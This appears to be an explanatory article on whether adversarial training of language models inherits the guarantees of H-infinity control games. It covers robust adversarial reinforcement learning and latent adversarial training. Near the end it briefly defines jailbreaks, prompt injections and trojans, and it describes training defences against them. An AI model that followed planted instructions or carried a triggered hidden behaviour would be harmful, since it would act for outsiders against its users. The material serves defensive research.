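# Does attacker-defender training of language models inherit the guarantees of H-infinity control games?

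## The disturbance-player game in H-infinity control and what it guarantees

H-infinity control is a branch of control engineering for machines that must keep working despite outside disturbances. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) lists helicopters, distillation columns and pressurised-water reactors among its uses. The designer does not know which disturbances will come and assigns no probabilities to them. She designs the controller against an imagined opponent, the disturbance player, who always picks the most damaging disturbance. The finished design comes with a proven upper limit on the damage any disturbance can do relative to its size.

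Developers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, similarly train a model against an opponent. The opponent may be a second model that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, or a small vector that the trainer adds to the numbers inside the network. In both fields, one side tries to keep damage low and the other tries to raise it. The guarantee in H-infinity control depends on particular features of the control game, so this resemblance alone doesn't establish a guarantee for language models. A training method that lacks those features needs a different basis for any guarantee.

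### Zero-sum games and saddle points

A game in the mathematical sense consists of players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs that depend on what all of them choose. In a zero-sum game between two players a single number f(u, w) settles the outcome. The player who chooses u wants it small, the player who chooses w wants it large, and whatever one gains the other loses. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player. When u* and w* are best responses to each other, the pair is a saddle point:

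f(u*, w) ≤ f(u*, w*) ≤ f(u, w*) for every u and every w.

The left inequality means that the maximiser cannot gain by changing strategy alone, and the right one means that the minimiser cannot either. *Differential Games* (Karaman, 2010) gives the same condition for a Nash equilibrium among any number of players, and in zero-sum games a Nash equilibrium is the same as a saddle point.

In a game with payoff f(u, w) = u² − w², the minimiser does best with u = 0 whatever w is, and the maximiser does best with w = 0 whatever u is, so (0, 0) is a saddle point. In a second game, both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and the payoff is f(u, w) = (u − w)². The minimiser wants to match the other number, and the maximiser wants to be far from it. If the maximiser moves second, the minimiser's best choice is u = 0, which gives a payoff of 1. If the minimiser moves second, it can copy w and make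 the payoff 0. Because the order of moves changes the result, this game has no saddle point unless the players may choose at random. The two games differ here because the first payoff curves downward in w and the second curves upward.

### How disturbance attenuation becomes a game

A controlled system has a state x, the numbers that describe its present condition; a control u, which the designer chooses; a disturbance w, which she does not choose; and an output z, into which she puts everything she wants to keep small, usually the state's departure from its target together with the control effort. In a linear system the state changes at the rate

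x' = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,

where the matrices A, B₁ and B₂ describe the machine. The energy of a signal is its squared size, integrated over time. The designer requires that, whenever the system starts at rest,

∫|z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫|w|² dt for every w of finite energy.

The gain of the controlled system is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size over all disturbances, where size means the square root of energy. The attenuation level γ is a proven upper bound on the gain. For a stable linear system, the gain equals the H∞ norm, which is the greatest amplification of a sine wave at any frequency and in any direction. H∞ control is named after this norm.

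Moving everything to one side turns the requirement into a game with the payoff

J(u, w) = ∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt.

The disturbance player's payoff is the output energy minus γ² times the disturbance energy. The designer requires that this payoff never be positive. In *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989) describe the control and disturbance inputs as the strategies of opposing players and note that the equations of their solution are those that arise in linear-quadratic differential games.

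The idea is much older than that solution. According to *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008), control theorists had recognised the role of game theory in robust design by the 1960s and early 1970s. But a controller has to react as events unfold, so the game must be dynamic, and the theory of dynamic games was not yet developed enough to provide a general method.

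In a differential game, both players act at every instant instead of making single moves, and their actions drive a state that obeys a differential equation. Bressan credits Isaacs with first developing the theory and recommends feedback strategies, rules that turn the current state into an action, when the players can observe that state. What each player observes is part of the game's definition and affects whether an equilibrium exists. Basar (2024) describes information structures in which a player sees the whole history of the state, a local part of it, or only a noisy measurement. *Some thoughts on saddle-point conditions and information structures in zero-sum differential games* analyzes a two-stage linear-quadratic game and finds saddle-point strategies whose existence conditions are stricter than those of the open-loop solution, in which the players fix their actions in advance.

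### A worked example

Let the state be a single number that grows if left alone, with

x' = x + u + w and z = (x, u), so that |z|² = x² + u².

The designer asks for γ² = 2. The solution method looks for a number p that satisfies the game's Riccati equation, a quadratic equation that in general has a matrix as its unknown:

2p + 1 − p²(1 − 1/γ²) = 0.

With γ² = 2 this becomes p² − 4p − 2 = 0, whose positive root is p = 2 + √6 ≈ 4.449. The controller is u = −px = −4.449x.

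To find the gain, consider any controller u = −kx with k > 1, which stability requires. Under a constant push w = 1, the state settles at 1/(k − 1) and the output energy per second at (1 + k²)/(k − 1)². Slow pushes are the worst for this system, so that expression is the squared gain. At k = 4.449 it is about 1.75, below the designer's limit of 2.

The ordinary optimal controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises ∫(x² + u²) dt assuming no disturbance. Its equation is 2p + 1 − p² = 0, which gives p = 1 + √2 and u = −2.414x. Its squared gain is about 3.41, nearly twice the H-infinity controller's. Without a disturbance, however, the regulator performs better. From a starting state of 1, the integral is 2.41 for the regulator and about a quarter higher, 3.01, for the H-infinity controller. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust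 Linear-Quadratic Control*, say that H-infinity controllers tend to be overly conservative, and derive bounds on this increase that depend on how easily inputs can move the system's state.

As γ grows, the penalty γ² makes disturbances not worth using, and the H-infinity controller approaches the regulator. As γ falls, the controller becomes more forceful, with k ≈ 22.5 at γ² = 1.1. At γ = 1 the squared term vanishes and the only root is p = −1/2, and for smaller γ no positive root exists either. The method fails in these cases because no controller can meet the bound, since the squared gain falls towards 1 as k grows but never reaches it.

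### Why the bound holds for every disturbance

The proof is a completion of the square. Differentiate px² along the motion of the system, which gives 2px(x + u + w), and add the result to the running payoff. Collecting terms,

x² + u² − γ²w² + (px²)' = (u + px)² − γ²(w − px/γ²)² + [2p + 1 − p²(1 − 1/γ²)]x².

The square bracket is the left side of the Riccati equation, so it is zero. Integrate from time 0, with the system at rest, to any later time T:

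∫(|z|² − γ²w²) dt = ∫(u + px)² dt − γ²∫(w − px/γ²)² dt − p·x(T)².

With u = −px, the first term on the right disappears, and the two that remain cannot be positive. Output energy therefore never exceeds γ² times disturbance energy for any w, however large. A constant push of size 1 produces about 1.75 units of output energy per second, and the bound allows 2. A push of size 100 produces about 17,500, and the bound allows 20,000. A large enough push would take a real machine outside the range where a linear model describes it, and the proof would no longer apply.

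The same identity gives the saddle point. The disturbance player's best choice makes the second square vanish, which gives w = px/γ² ≈ 2.22x and pushes the state further in the direction it has already moved. Against this disturbance, any control that brings the state back to rest adds (u + px)² to the payoff whenever it departs from u = −px. Doyle and colleagues carry out this calculation for systems of any dimension and identify the pair as a saddle point. The bound needs only one of the two saddle inequalities, J(u*, w) ≤ 0 for every w. The other shows that no other admissible controller does better against the disturbance w = px/γ².

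In the general case p becomes a matrix X that must solve

AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0,

where C₁ picks out the part of the state that enters the output. Doyle and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the system and with the full state observed, a stabilising controller with gain below γ exists if and only if this equation has a stabilising solution that is positive semidefinite, the matrix counterpart of p ≥ 0. When the controller sees only noisy measurements, the test involves a second Riccati equation for estimation and a condition that couples the two solutions. The controller must then estimate the best control action as though the worst disturbance were present.

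### The certificate needs no opponent

Someone who doubts the guarantee in the example can check it with only the model of the system, the controller −4.449x and the number p. Substituting p into the Riccati equation and checking its sign takes a minute, and the completed square then proves the guarantee. Such a proof object is called a certificate. Nobody has to simulate disturbances or build or train the disturbance player, whose best strategy also comes from the same equation. Mannini and colleagues remark that no game takes place in actual operation, where the controller applies its rule and the disturbances are whatever they happen to be.

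Certificates also work for controllers of unknown origin. For u = −kx, it is enough to find some p ≥ 0 with

2(1 − k)p + 1 + k² + p²/γ² ≤ 0.

For the regulator with k = 2.414, no such p exists at γ² = 2, but p = 4.95 works at γ² = 3.5. The check would be the same if engineers had found the controller by trial and error or by reinforcement learning. This separation between finding a controller and verifying it is easily lost when the disturbance player is a neural network, because a learned opponent provides evidence about the attacks it has found but doesn't bound the effect of other attacks.

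### A price and a budget

A designer can give the disturbance player a fixed energy budget instead of penalizing the energy it uses. Lee and colleagues treat both versions for a discrete-time system subject to random noise and adversarial disturbances. The penalized version has a closed-form solution from one Riccati equation, provided that the equation's solution P stays below the penalty weight γ². If P reached γ², additional disturbance could increase the adversary's objective by more than the added penalty, and the adversary would increase the disturbance without limit. To solve the budgeted version, they search over penalty weights. The algorithm lowers the weight when the worst disturbance uses less energy than the budget allows and raises it when the disturbance uses more. They add that most adversarial problems in machine learning have no such closed form for the worst perturbation.

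Limiting the disturbance's total energy can remove the saddle point. Mannini and colleagues study this case and find that a saddle point exists when the starting state is far from the origin, but not when it is near. Near the origin, the order of moves matters, as with (u − w)² above, and the disturbance player gains by moving second. In one of their scalar examples, with two time steps and an energy bound of 1, there is no saddle point for starting states between −√3 and √3. The worst-case guarantee still holds there because it comes from letting the disturbance player move last, but the two strategies are no longer best responses to each other.

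### Modelling errors and the small-gain theorem

The small-gain theorem extends the bound on outside disturbances to errors in the model, so the bound can be useful even when the model isn't exact. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) traces the theorem to Zames in 1966. If two stable systems feed each other in a loop and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable, because a signal shrinks each time it goes round. NASA's workshop course *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) proves the single-channel case from the Nyquist criterion. When the loop gain stays below 1 at every frequency, the loop's frequency curve stays inside the unit circle, so it cannot encircle the critical point −1, as instability would require.

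A modelling error acts as a disturbance that depends on the output. Suppose the true system in the example is x' = (1 + a)x + (1 + b)u. The extra terms ax + bu enter exactly where w does, and the gain of this error is √(a² + b²). The H-infinity controller has gain √1.75 ≈ 1.32, so the loop stays stable for every error with gain below 1/1.32 ≈ 0.76. The ordinary regulator has gain 1.85, so its margin is only 1/1.85 ≈ 0.54. Realistic errors can reach that limit. If the state grows at rate 1.207 instead of 1 and the actuator delivers half the intended force, the regulator's correction exactly cancels the growth and the state never returns to its target. With the same errors, the H-infinity controller still brings the state back to its target, at a rate of about 1.02.

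The error can be any stable linear system of small enough gain, such as a delay or a vibration that the model omits. This limit on the gain is exact, because any larger set of errors includes one that destabilises the loop, and the proof constructs it. NASA constructs such an error for a controller whose relevant gain is 1.42. The error has size 0.70 and makes the system oscillate at 199 radians per second. Engineers can then run that error in a detailed simulation. For a simplified spinning satellite the gain is 10.05, so the guarantee covers only errors smaller than about 0.1.

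These guarantees cover only errors that enter through the channel the designer modelled, and only their effects on the quantities she included in z.

### Five things that the control game supplies

An adversarial training method may keep some of the following and lose others.

1. *A priced or bounded opponent.* Without a price or a budget, an opponent facing a linear system can do unlimited damage, and a worst case has no meaning.
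2. *A measure of damage per unit of attack.* The gain requires a scale for attacks and a scale for damage, with a ratio between them that stays finite over the whole attack set, the collection of attacks that the guarantee covers.
3. *A saddle point.* The controller is then a best response to the worst disturbance, and the worst disturbance to the controller, so neither is merely tuned to a weak version of the other.
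4. *A method that finds it.* For linear systems this is a Riccati equation plus a search over γ, and the method also detects when no solution exists.
5. *A certificate.* Anyone can check the bound afterwards without repeating the design or running an opponent.

A controller can have a valid certificate without a saddle point. Two players can also reach a saddle point in a game whose payoff doesn't bound any quantity of interest.

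### Terms from language-model training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far, and it produces an answer by drawing one token at a time. Each layer of the network passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A latent perturbation is a vector added to the activations. It can be arbitrarily small, whereas the smallest possible change to a prompt is a change of one token.

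In reinforcement learning, a model's answers receive numerical rewards, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. For safety training, the reward often comes from a judge, another language model that grades whether an answer is harmful. In attacker-defender training, the attacker writes adversarial prompts, the defender learns to answer them safely, and the judge scores the exchange. Training in which both adapt to each other is called co-training. It is also called self-play if one model takes both roles or the players learn by playing each other. The judge serves the same purpose as the output z in control, but unlike the exact formula x² + u², it can misgrade an answer, and either player may learn to exploit the mistake.

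Training on reward alone tends to push a model into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer y and π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for it, the penalty is

β · E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

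where E denotes the average over answers that the trained model gives. The weight β sets the price of departure. An answer that the trained model produces twice as often as the reference model contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the average, weighted by how often it occurs.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two recurring kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the outsider instead of its user. Researchers usually measure jailbreaks with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack method obtains a harmful answer. This rate is an average over chosen requests and a chosen method, whereas gain is the maximum over all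 possible disturbances, so a model with an attack success rate of zero may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

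## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: the disturbance player becomes a neural network

A designer with a linear model gets the H-infinity controller and the worst disturbance from the same Riccati equation. Without such a model, two learning programs can search for the pair by trial and error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper by Morimoto and Doya that preceded their 2005 journal article of the same name, brought the H-infinity payoff into reinforcement learning in this way. An actor chooses the control, a disturber chooses the disturbance, and a critic estimates how much reward will accumulate from each state. The reward at each instant is the task reward plus γ²|w|². The actor maximises this sum and the disturber minimises it, so the disturber is penalised by γ² per unit of energy, as in the control game.

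Morimoto and Doya first simulated a pendulum near its upright position, where the motion is almost linear. Starting from a stabilising controller designed in advance, the critic's value function converged to the Riccati solution, and the learned control and disturbance rules came close to those the equation gives. They then trained a controller on the nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up, with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. It still succeeded at 3 kg and 0.3, where a standard reinforcement learner failed. The standard learner needed fewer swings on the original pendulum, however. In this task a partial differential equation replaces the Riccati equation, and the learned value function only approximates its solution. The evidence of robustness therefore comes from the trials, without a proved bound on the gain.

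### Two networks and five simulated robots

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They cite Başar and Bernhard's book on H-infinity control for the view that modelling errors act like extra forces. If so, a controller that has learned to withstand hostile forces in a simulator should also cope with a real robot whose mass or friction differs from the simulated one.

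Their method, usually shortened to RARL, trains a controller and a disturbance player, each a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. At every time step both observe the robot's state. The controller drives the joints or the cart, and the disturbance player applies forces at fixed points on the body. When the controller receives a reward r, the disturbance player receives −r. Training goes through the following cycle:

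1. Hold the disturbance player fixed, run the simulator with both players acting, and adjust the controller towards higher reward. Repeat for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the controller fixed, collect new runs, and adjust the disturbance player towards lower reward, again for a set number of updates.
3. Return to step 1 with the updated disturbance player.

Pinto and colleagues ran this cycle 100 times for the pendulum and 500 times for each of the other robots. The baseline used the same learning algorithm without a disturbance player. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, and the table gives the average reward of the best one, tested without disturbance.

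| Task | Where the disturbance player pushes | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer, three links in a viscous fluid | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

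The best RARL policy beat the best baseline policy on two tasks and did slightly worse on two others. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on every task except the easy pendulum, where the two methods did equally well. RARL policies also kept more of their reward when Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass and friction after training. The learned disturbances made physical sense, since the disturbance player pushed an already leaning pole further in the same direction, as the worst disturbance does in the scalar example.

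### The price becomes a cap

RARL's reward does not penalize disturbance energy. The only limit on the disturbance player is a maximum force set by the experimenter. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong opponent can always prevent the controller from doing its task.

A cap keeps the opponent bounded but creates a different game, in which force up to the cap carries no penalty. As with a fixed energy budget, this game may have no saddle point. Pinto and colleagues appeal to results on the equivalence of minimax and Nash equilibria in Markov games, where the state changes at random depending on both players' actions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) states the existence guarantee for finite sets of states and actions, but the simulated robots have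 continuous ones.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning also lacks the certificate that H-infinity control provides. Pinto and colleagues tested a finished controller by training a new disturbance player against it and measuring the reward that remained. Such tests, like gain estimates based on simulated runs, provide evidence but no worst-case guarantee. In *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021) search iteratively for the most amplified input, and note that this typically gives a lower bound on the gain, while a robust design needs an upper bound. Without an upper bound, designers cannot use the small-gain theorem to determine which errors in mass or friction a controller will tolerate, and tests cover only the values they tried.

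### A disturbance player with no best response

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar took the method back to linear systems with quadratic costs. They restored the penalty on disturbances and assumed that both players could compute exact gradients. Even under these favourable conditions, they found that alternating greedy updates to the two players can easily destabilise the system.

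For example, suppose training in the scalar system x' = x + u + w, with γ² = 2, starts from the ordinary optimal controller, u = −2.414x, which is stable without disturbances. Its squared gain is 3.41, so a constant push of size 1 eventually produces 3.41 units of output energy per second. Subtracting the penalty of 2 on the disturbance leaves the disturbance player a net payoff of 1.41 per second. A longer or harder push increases the total, so the payoff has no maximum and the disturbance player has no best response to learn.

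A learner restricted to simple rules of the form w = lx meets the same problem. Against u = −kx, from a starting state of 1, its payoff is

(1 + k² − 2l²) / (2(k − 1 − l)),

as long as l stays below k − 1. For k = 2.414 the payoff is 2.41 at l = 0, 5.83 at l = 1 and more than 100 at l = 1.4. It goes to infinity as l approaches 1.414, where the push cancels the controller's correction and the state no longer returns to zero. Gradient ascent leads straight to that edge. Against the H-infinity controller, with k = 4.449, the payoff instead peaks at l = 2.22 and then falls, so a best response exists. The dividing line is k = 2 + √3 ≈ 3.73, where the squared gain equals the price of 2.

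Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this failure on a one-dimensional system in discrete time. The penalty weight on the disturbance is 2.07, and the squared gain of their starting controller, calculated from the numbers they give, is 3.64. The controller stabilises the system on its own, but training the disturbance player against it made the combined system unstable. They prove that the disturbance player has a unique stabilising best response whenever the controller's squared gain is below the penalty weight, and they call such a controller robustly stabilising.

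The greedy method can fail even from a robust start if each player trains to completion before the other moves. In the scalar system, k = 10 is a forceful controller with a squared gain of only 1.25, and the disturbance player's best response to it is w = 3.48x. Suppose that rule stays fixed while the controller improves. The payoff subtracts 2w², or about 24x², as a penalty on the disturbance player, so the penalty grows with the state. The controller can therefore lower the payoff without limit by weakening its own correction towards k = 4.48, where the loop becomes unstable. This works because the disturbance player keeps following its fixed rule even when a smaller disturbance would serve it better. In this system the failure occurs from every starting value of k above about 7.2. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in their own example. They started from a robustly stabilising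 controller and gave the disturbance player 100 updates. The controller's next updates led to instability, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

### Double-loop training

The proposed remedy uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains the disturbance player to its best response against the current controller. The outer loop then changes the controller by only one small gradient step, and the inner loop starts afresh. Starting from k = 10 in the scalar system, each outer step lowers k slightly, which weakens the next best response, and k settles at 4.449.

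Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the saddle-point controller from any robustly stabilising start, provided the step size stays below an explicit limit. Every controller along the way remains robustly stabilising. The limit matters because a large step could cross the stability boundary while the worst-case cost is still low. From a starting state of 1 in the scalar system, the cost is 4.45 at the saddle point and only 5.46 at k = 3.73, but infinite for any smaller k. In their 2019 work on policy optimization, Zhang and colleagues had already identified this finite cost at the boundary as the main obstacle to a convergence proof, and had shown that two particular gradient methods still keep the gain bound.

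If the starting controller is not robust enough, the 2020 method first adjusts it until its computed gain falls below the required level. After this adjustment, even simpler schemes in which both players take single steps converged in the simulations, though without a proof. The adjustment requires being able to compute the gain or estimate it reliably, which linear control theory allows. Once the gain is below the required level, the controller satisfies the attenuation bound before adversarial training begins. The guarantee therefore comes from the initial gain calculation, and double-loop training preserves the bound while improving the worst-case cost.

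### Putting a price back

For nonlinear systems, imbalance between the players remains a practical problem. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful disturbance player is easier to learn than a stable controller. *UACER* (2025) still describes training by alternating updates and reports convergence difficulties.

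In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) attribute the instability to the lack of a penalty on disturbance energy and replace RARL's payoff with the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated disturbance energy. The disturbance player then gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the energy. On a simulated double pendulum under a constant sideways force of 4, their controllers fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while those from the main comparison methods, including RARL, fell in 54 to 100 per cent. On the easier single pendulum, RARL had the lower average cost both without a force and under the largest one, though the differences were not statistically significant. The penalty therefore seems to help most where an unrestrained opponent does the most harm, but two pendulum tasks are limited evidence for this.

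Lee and Lee state that their ratio is not an H-infinity guarantee, because they evaluate it for one learned pair of players and not as a maximum over all disturbances. The H-infinity gain also assumes a system that starts at rest, whereas their pendulums start slightly off balance and incur some cost even when undisturbed. Shrinking the disturbance toward zero would therefore make the ratio arbitrarily large without doing any damage. The practical algorithm adds a constant to its denominators, which weakens the disturbance player's incentive to do this.

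Convergence proofs exist for more restricted games. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) treats a linear system with unknown dynamics. The algorithm estimates a model from data, selects one for which the game's Riccati equation has a solution, and computes the saddle-point strategies from it. Its guarantee assumes that the observed motion stays varied enough to identify the system. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), an opponent generates hazardous trajectories for a driving policy, and a KL constraint keeps the opponent close to a reference model. Alternating updates converge to a Nash equilibrium in an idealised version of that game. For broader classes of robust zero-sum games, *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) gives guarantees under structural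 assumptions but lists convergence to equilibrium as an open problem.

### Certificates for neural controllers

A certificate can also return without any equilibrium, if the opponent attacks the proof instead of the robot. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a neural controller together with a storage function V, which plays the part of px² in the scalar proof. For a disturbance d and an output e, the pair must satisfy

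V(next state) − V(state) ≤ γ²|d|² − |e|²

at every state in a chosen region and for every allowed disturbance. Adding up this inequality over time gives the gain bound, just as integrating the completed square does.

During training, a gradient search looks for states and disturbances that violate the inequality, and the two networks learn from these violations. Afterwards a separate program, α,β-CROWN, divides the region into small boxes and computes rigorous bounds on each, so a successful check shows that the inequality holds at every point in the region. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) uses a similar cycle, in which a logical solver checks the learned functions and returns counterexamples for further training.

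Junnarkar and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum with limited motor torque and a disturbance of at most a tenth of that torque. They certified a region of states 78 times as large as the one a conventional method based on matrix inequalities could certify. Most of the improvement came from the checker, which certified a region 51 times as large as the conventional method's before any adversarial training. Training then enlarged that region by 52 per cent. The gradient search found no violation in an area of 13.1 (in units of angle times angular velocity), but the checker could certify an area of only 12.5.

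The certified γ was 100, which is a loose bound in the units used. Verification took 26 minutes, even though the closed loop had only four state variables. The method also requires equations for the system and a numerical range for every disturbance.

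## Latent adversarial training: a bounded opponent inside the network

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the disturbance player pushes on a robot. The system under control can also be a neural network, in which each layer transforms a signal and an opponent disturbs it. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) formulated the adversarial training of image classifiers as a differential game of this kind. Latent adversarial training uses a similar opponent to disturb the inner layers of language models.

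### The min-max objective

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier choose the wrong label. In 2018 Madry and colleagues proposed training the classifier on the most damaging small change to each image. The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + η, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and η for the perturbation. The loss ℓ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The number ε is a budget for the opponent. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Zhang and colleagues set it to 8/255, so that each colour value could move by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

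The opponent moves second and may choose a different η for every image, while the same weights must work for all images. The trainer therefore faces a new maximisation problem at every weight update. If she takes 40 gradient steps on it, training takes about 40 times as much computation as usual.

### Layers as time steps

In the differential game, the layer number takes the place of time and the activations are the state. One player controls the weights of all layers, and the other controls the perturbation:

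x₁ = f₀(x₀ + η, θ₀), and xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, θₜ) for t = 1, …, T − 1.

The payoff J(θ, η) is the average over N training images of the final loss ℓ(x_T) plus a regularisation term Rₜ at each layer, such as a penalty on large weights. The weight player minimises J and the opponent maximises it.

The opponent acts only once, before the first layer, so in control terms it chooses the starting state. H-infinity control instead assumes that the system starts at rest and the disturbance acts from then on.

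To find conditions for optimal play, Zhang and colleagues use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard tool of optimal control. It attaches to each layer a vector pₜ, the co-state, and a function called the Hamiltonian:

Hₜ(x, p, θ) = p · fₜ(x, θ) − Rₜ(x, θ)/N.

The co-state starts at the last layer as p_T = −∇ℓ(x_T)/N and is computed backwards from there by the rule pₜ = ∇ₓHₜ(xₜ, pₜ₊₁, θₜ). Ignoring regularisation, pₜ is the negative gradient of the average loss with respect to the activations at layer t, so moving the activations slightly along pₜ lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the same vectors.

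The principle then states that the weights of every layer maximise that layer's Hamiltonian, while the perturbation minimises the Hamiltonian of the first layer. For the first layer, with sums over the images,

H₀(x₀ + η, p₁, θ₀\*) ≥ H₀(x₀ + η\*, p₁, θ₀\*) ≥ H₀(x₀ + η\*, p₁, θ₀)

for every allowed η and θ₀. Raising the Hamiltonians by gradient steps in the weights turns out to be ordinary gradient descent on the loss.

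### Why the opponent needs only the first layer

The perturbation appears only in f₀. The later layers affect the opponent's choice only through p₁, which measures how the loss responds to the first layer's output. Once p₁ is known, the opponent has to minimise p₁ · f₀(x₀ + η, θ₀), which involves a single layer.

The usual method runs a full forward and backward pass through the network for each step of the perturbation. YOPO computes p₁ with one full pass, then holds it fixed for n steps that use only the first layer. It repeats this m times because p₁ becomes less accurate as η changes. Each full pass also provides a gradient for the weights, whereas the usual method updates the weights using only the final perturbation.

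On Wide ResNet-34, a large network, training with ten full passes per perturbation took 2,713 minutes and gave 47.0 per cent accuracy under a 20-step attack. YOPO with m = 5 and n = 3 took 476 minutes and reached 48.0 per cent. Both robust networks had about 87 per cent accuracy on clean images, while ordinary training gave 95.0 per cent on clean images and zero under attack.

Some of the saving came from a shorter schedule, since Zhang and colleagues ran the usual method for 105 passes through the training set and YOPO for 40. Time per pass also fell, from about 26 minutes to 12. They argue that YOPO needs fewer passes because it uses every intermediate perturbation to update the weights.

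### A necessary condition without a saddle point

A saddle point of the game requires saddle-point inequalities for J itself. The inequalities for H₀ have the same form, but they hold the co-state fixed and concern only the first layer's Hamiltonian.

A network with one layer and one activation shows the difference. Let x₁ = η − θ, where η and θ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be x₁². This is the game (u − w)², which has no saddle point. At θ = η = 0 the loss and the co-state are both zero, so the Hamiltonian is zero whatever either player does, and every condition holds. But the opponent could raise the loss from 0 to 1 by moving to either end of its range.

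The weight with the best worst case in this game is θ = 0, and η = 1 is one of the most damaging replies. The co-state is then −2 and the Hamiltonian is −2(η − θ), which the weight player could increase by moving to θ = 1. The min-max solution therefore violates the condition. The theorem in *You Only Propagate Once* is worded for min-max solutions in general, but its proof applies the one-player principle to each side with the other side's choice fixed, which assumes that each choice is optimal against the other. The conditions can therefore describe an existing saddle point but cannot prove that one exists.

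The Riccati solution gives more information than the co-state because the function px² assigns a value to every state, while the co-state describes how the loss changes near one path through the network. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) makes the same comparison for optimal control in general. Dynamic programming computes such a value function and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimality, but is intractable when the state has thousands of dimensions. The maximum principle is tractable but gives only a necessary condition.

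Chen and colleagues also class YOPO as open-loop control, because the weights stay fixed once training ends. Their alternative adds feedback. For each new input, a solver computes corrections that move the activations back towards the region where clean data lie. On a synthetic two-class problem, 1,000 iterations of the solver raised accuracy on attacked data from 86 to 100 per cent. They prove an error bound for the simplified case where the activation functions and the model of the clean region are both linear.

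### Moving the opponent into a language model

A language model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. Embedding-space adversarial training adds the perturbation to these vectors because text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 8 steps out of 255, and gradients cannot pass through tokenization. This method is the closest counterpart of x₀ + η. Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation at a deeper layer.

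Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Casper and colleagues aim to protect the model against failures that nobody has found yet, such as new jailbreaks and trojans (hidden behaviours planted during training and set off by a particular trigger). They don't expect a real attacker to reach the activations. But a search over prompts may never hit a trojan's trigger, while perturbing the activations might set off the same behaviour directly. Some perturbed activations correspond to no input, because a layer's outputs don't fill the whole space of possible activations. Casper and colleagues think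 the method could cover failures missing from the developer's tests because it isn't limited to activations that real inputs produce.

In this first version, the opponent raises the loss on the correct answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the opponent a specific target. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. In the basic form, the opponent searches for the perturbation that minimises L(ỹ), the loss on the harmful answer, and the model learns to minimise L(y), the loss on the refusal, under that perturbation. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because one perturbation could make both answers more likely.

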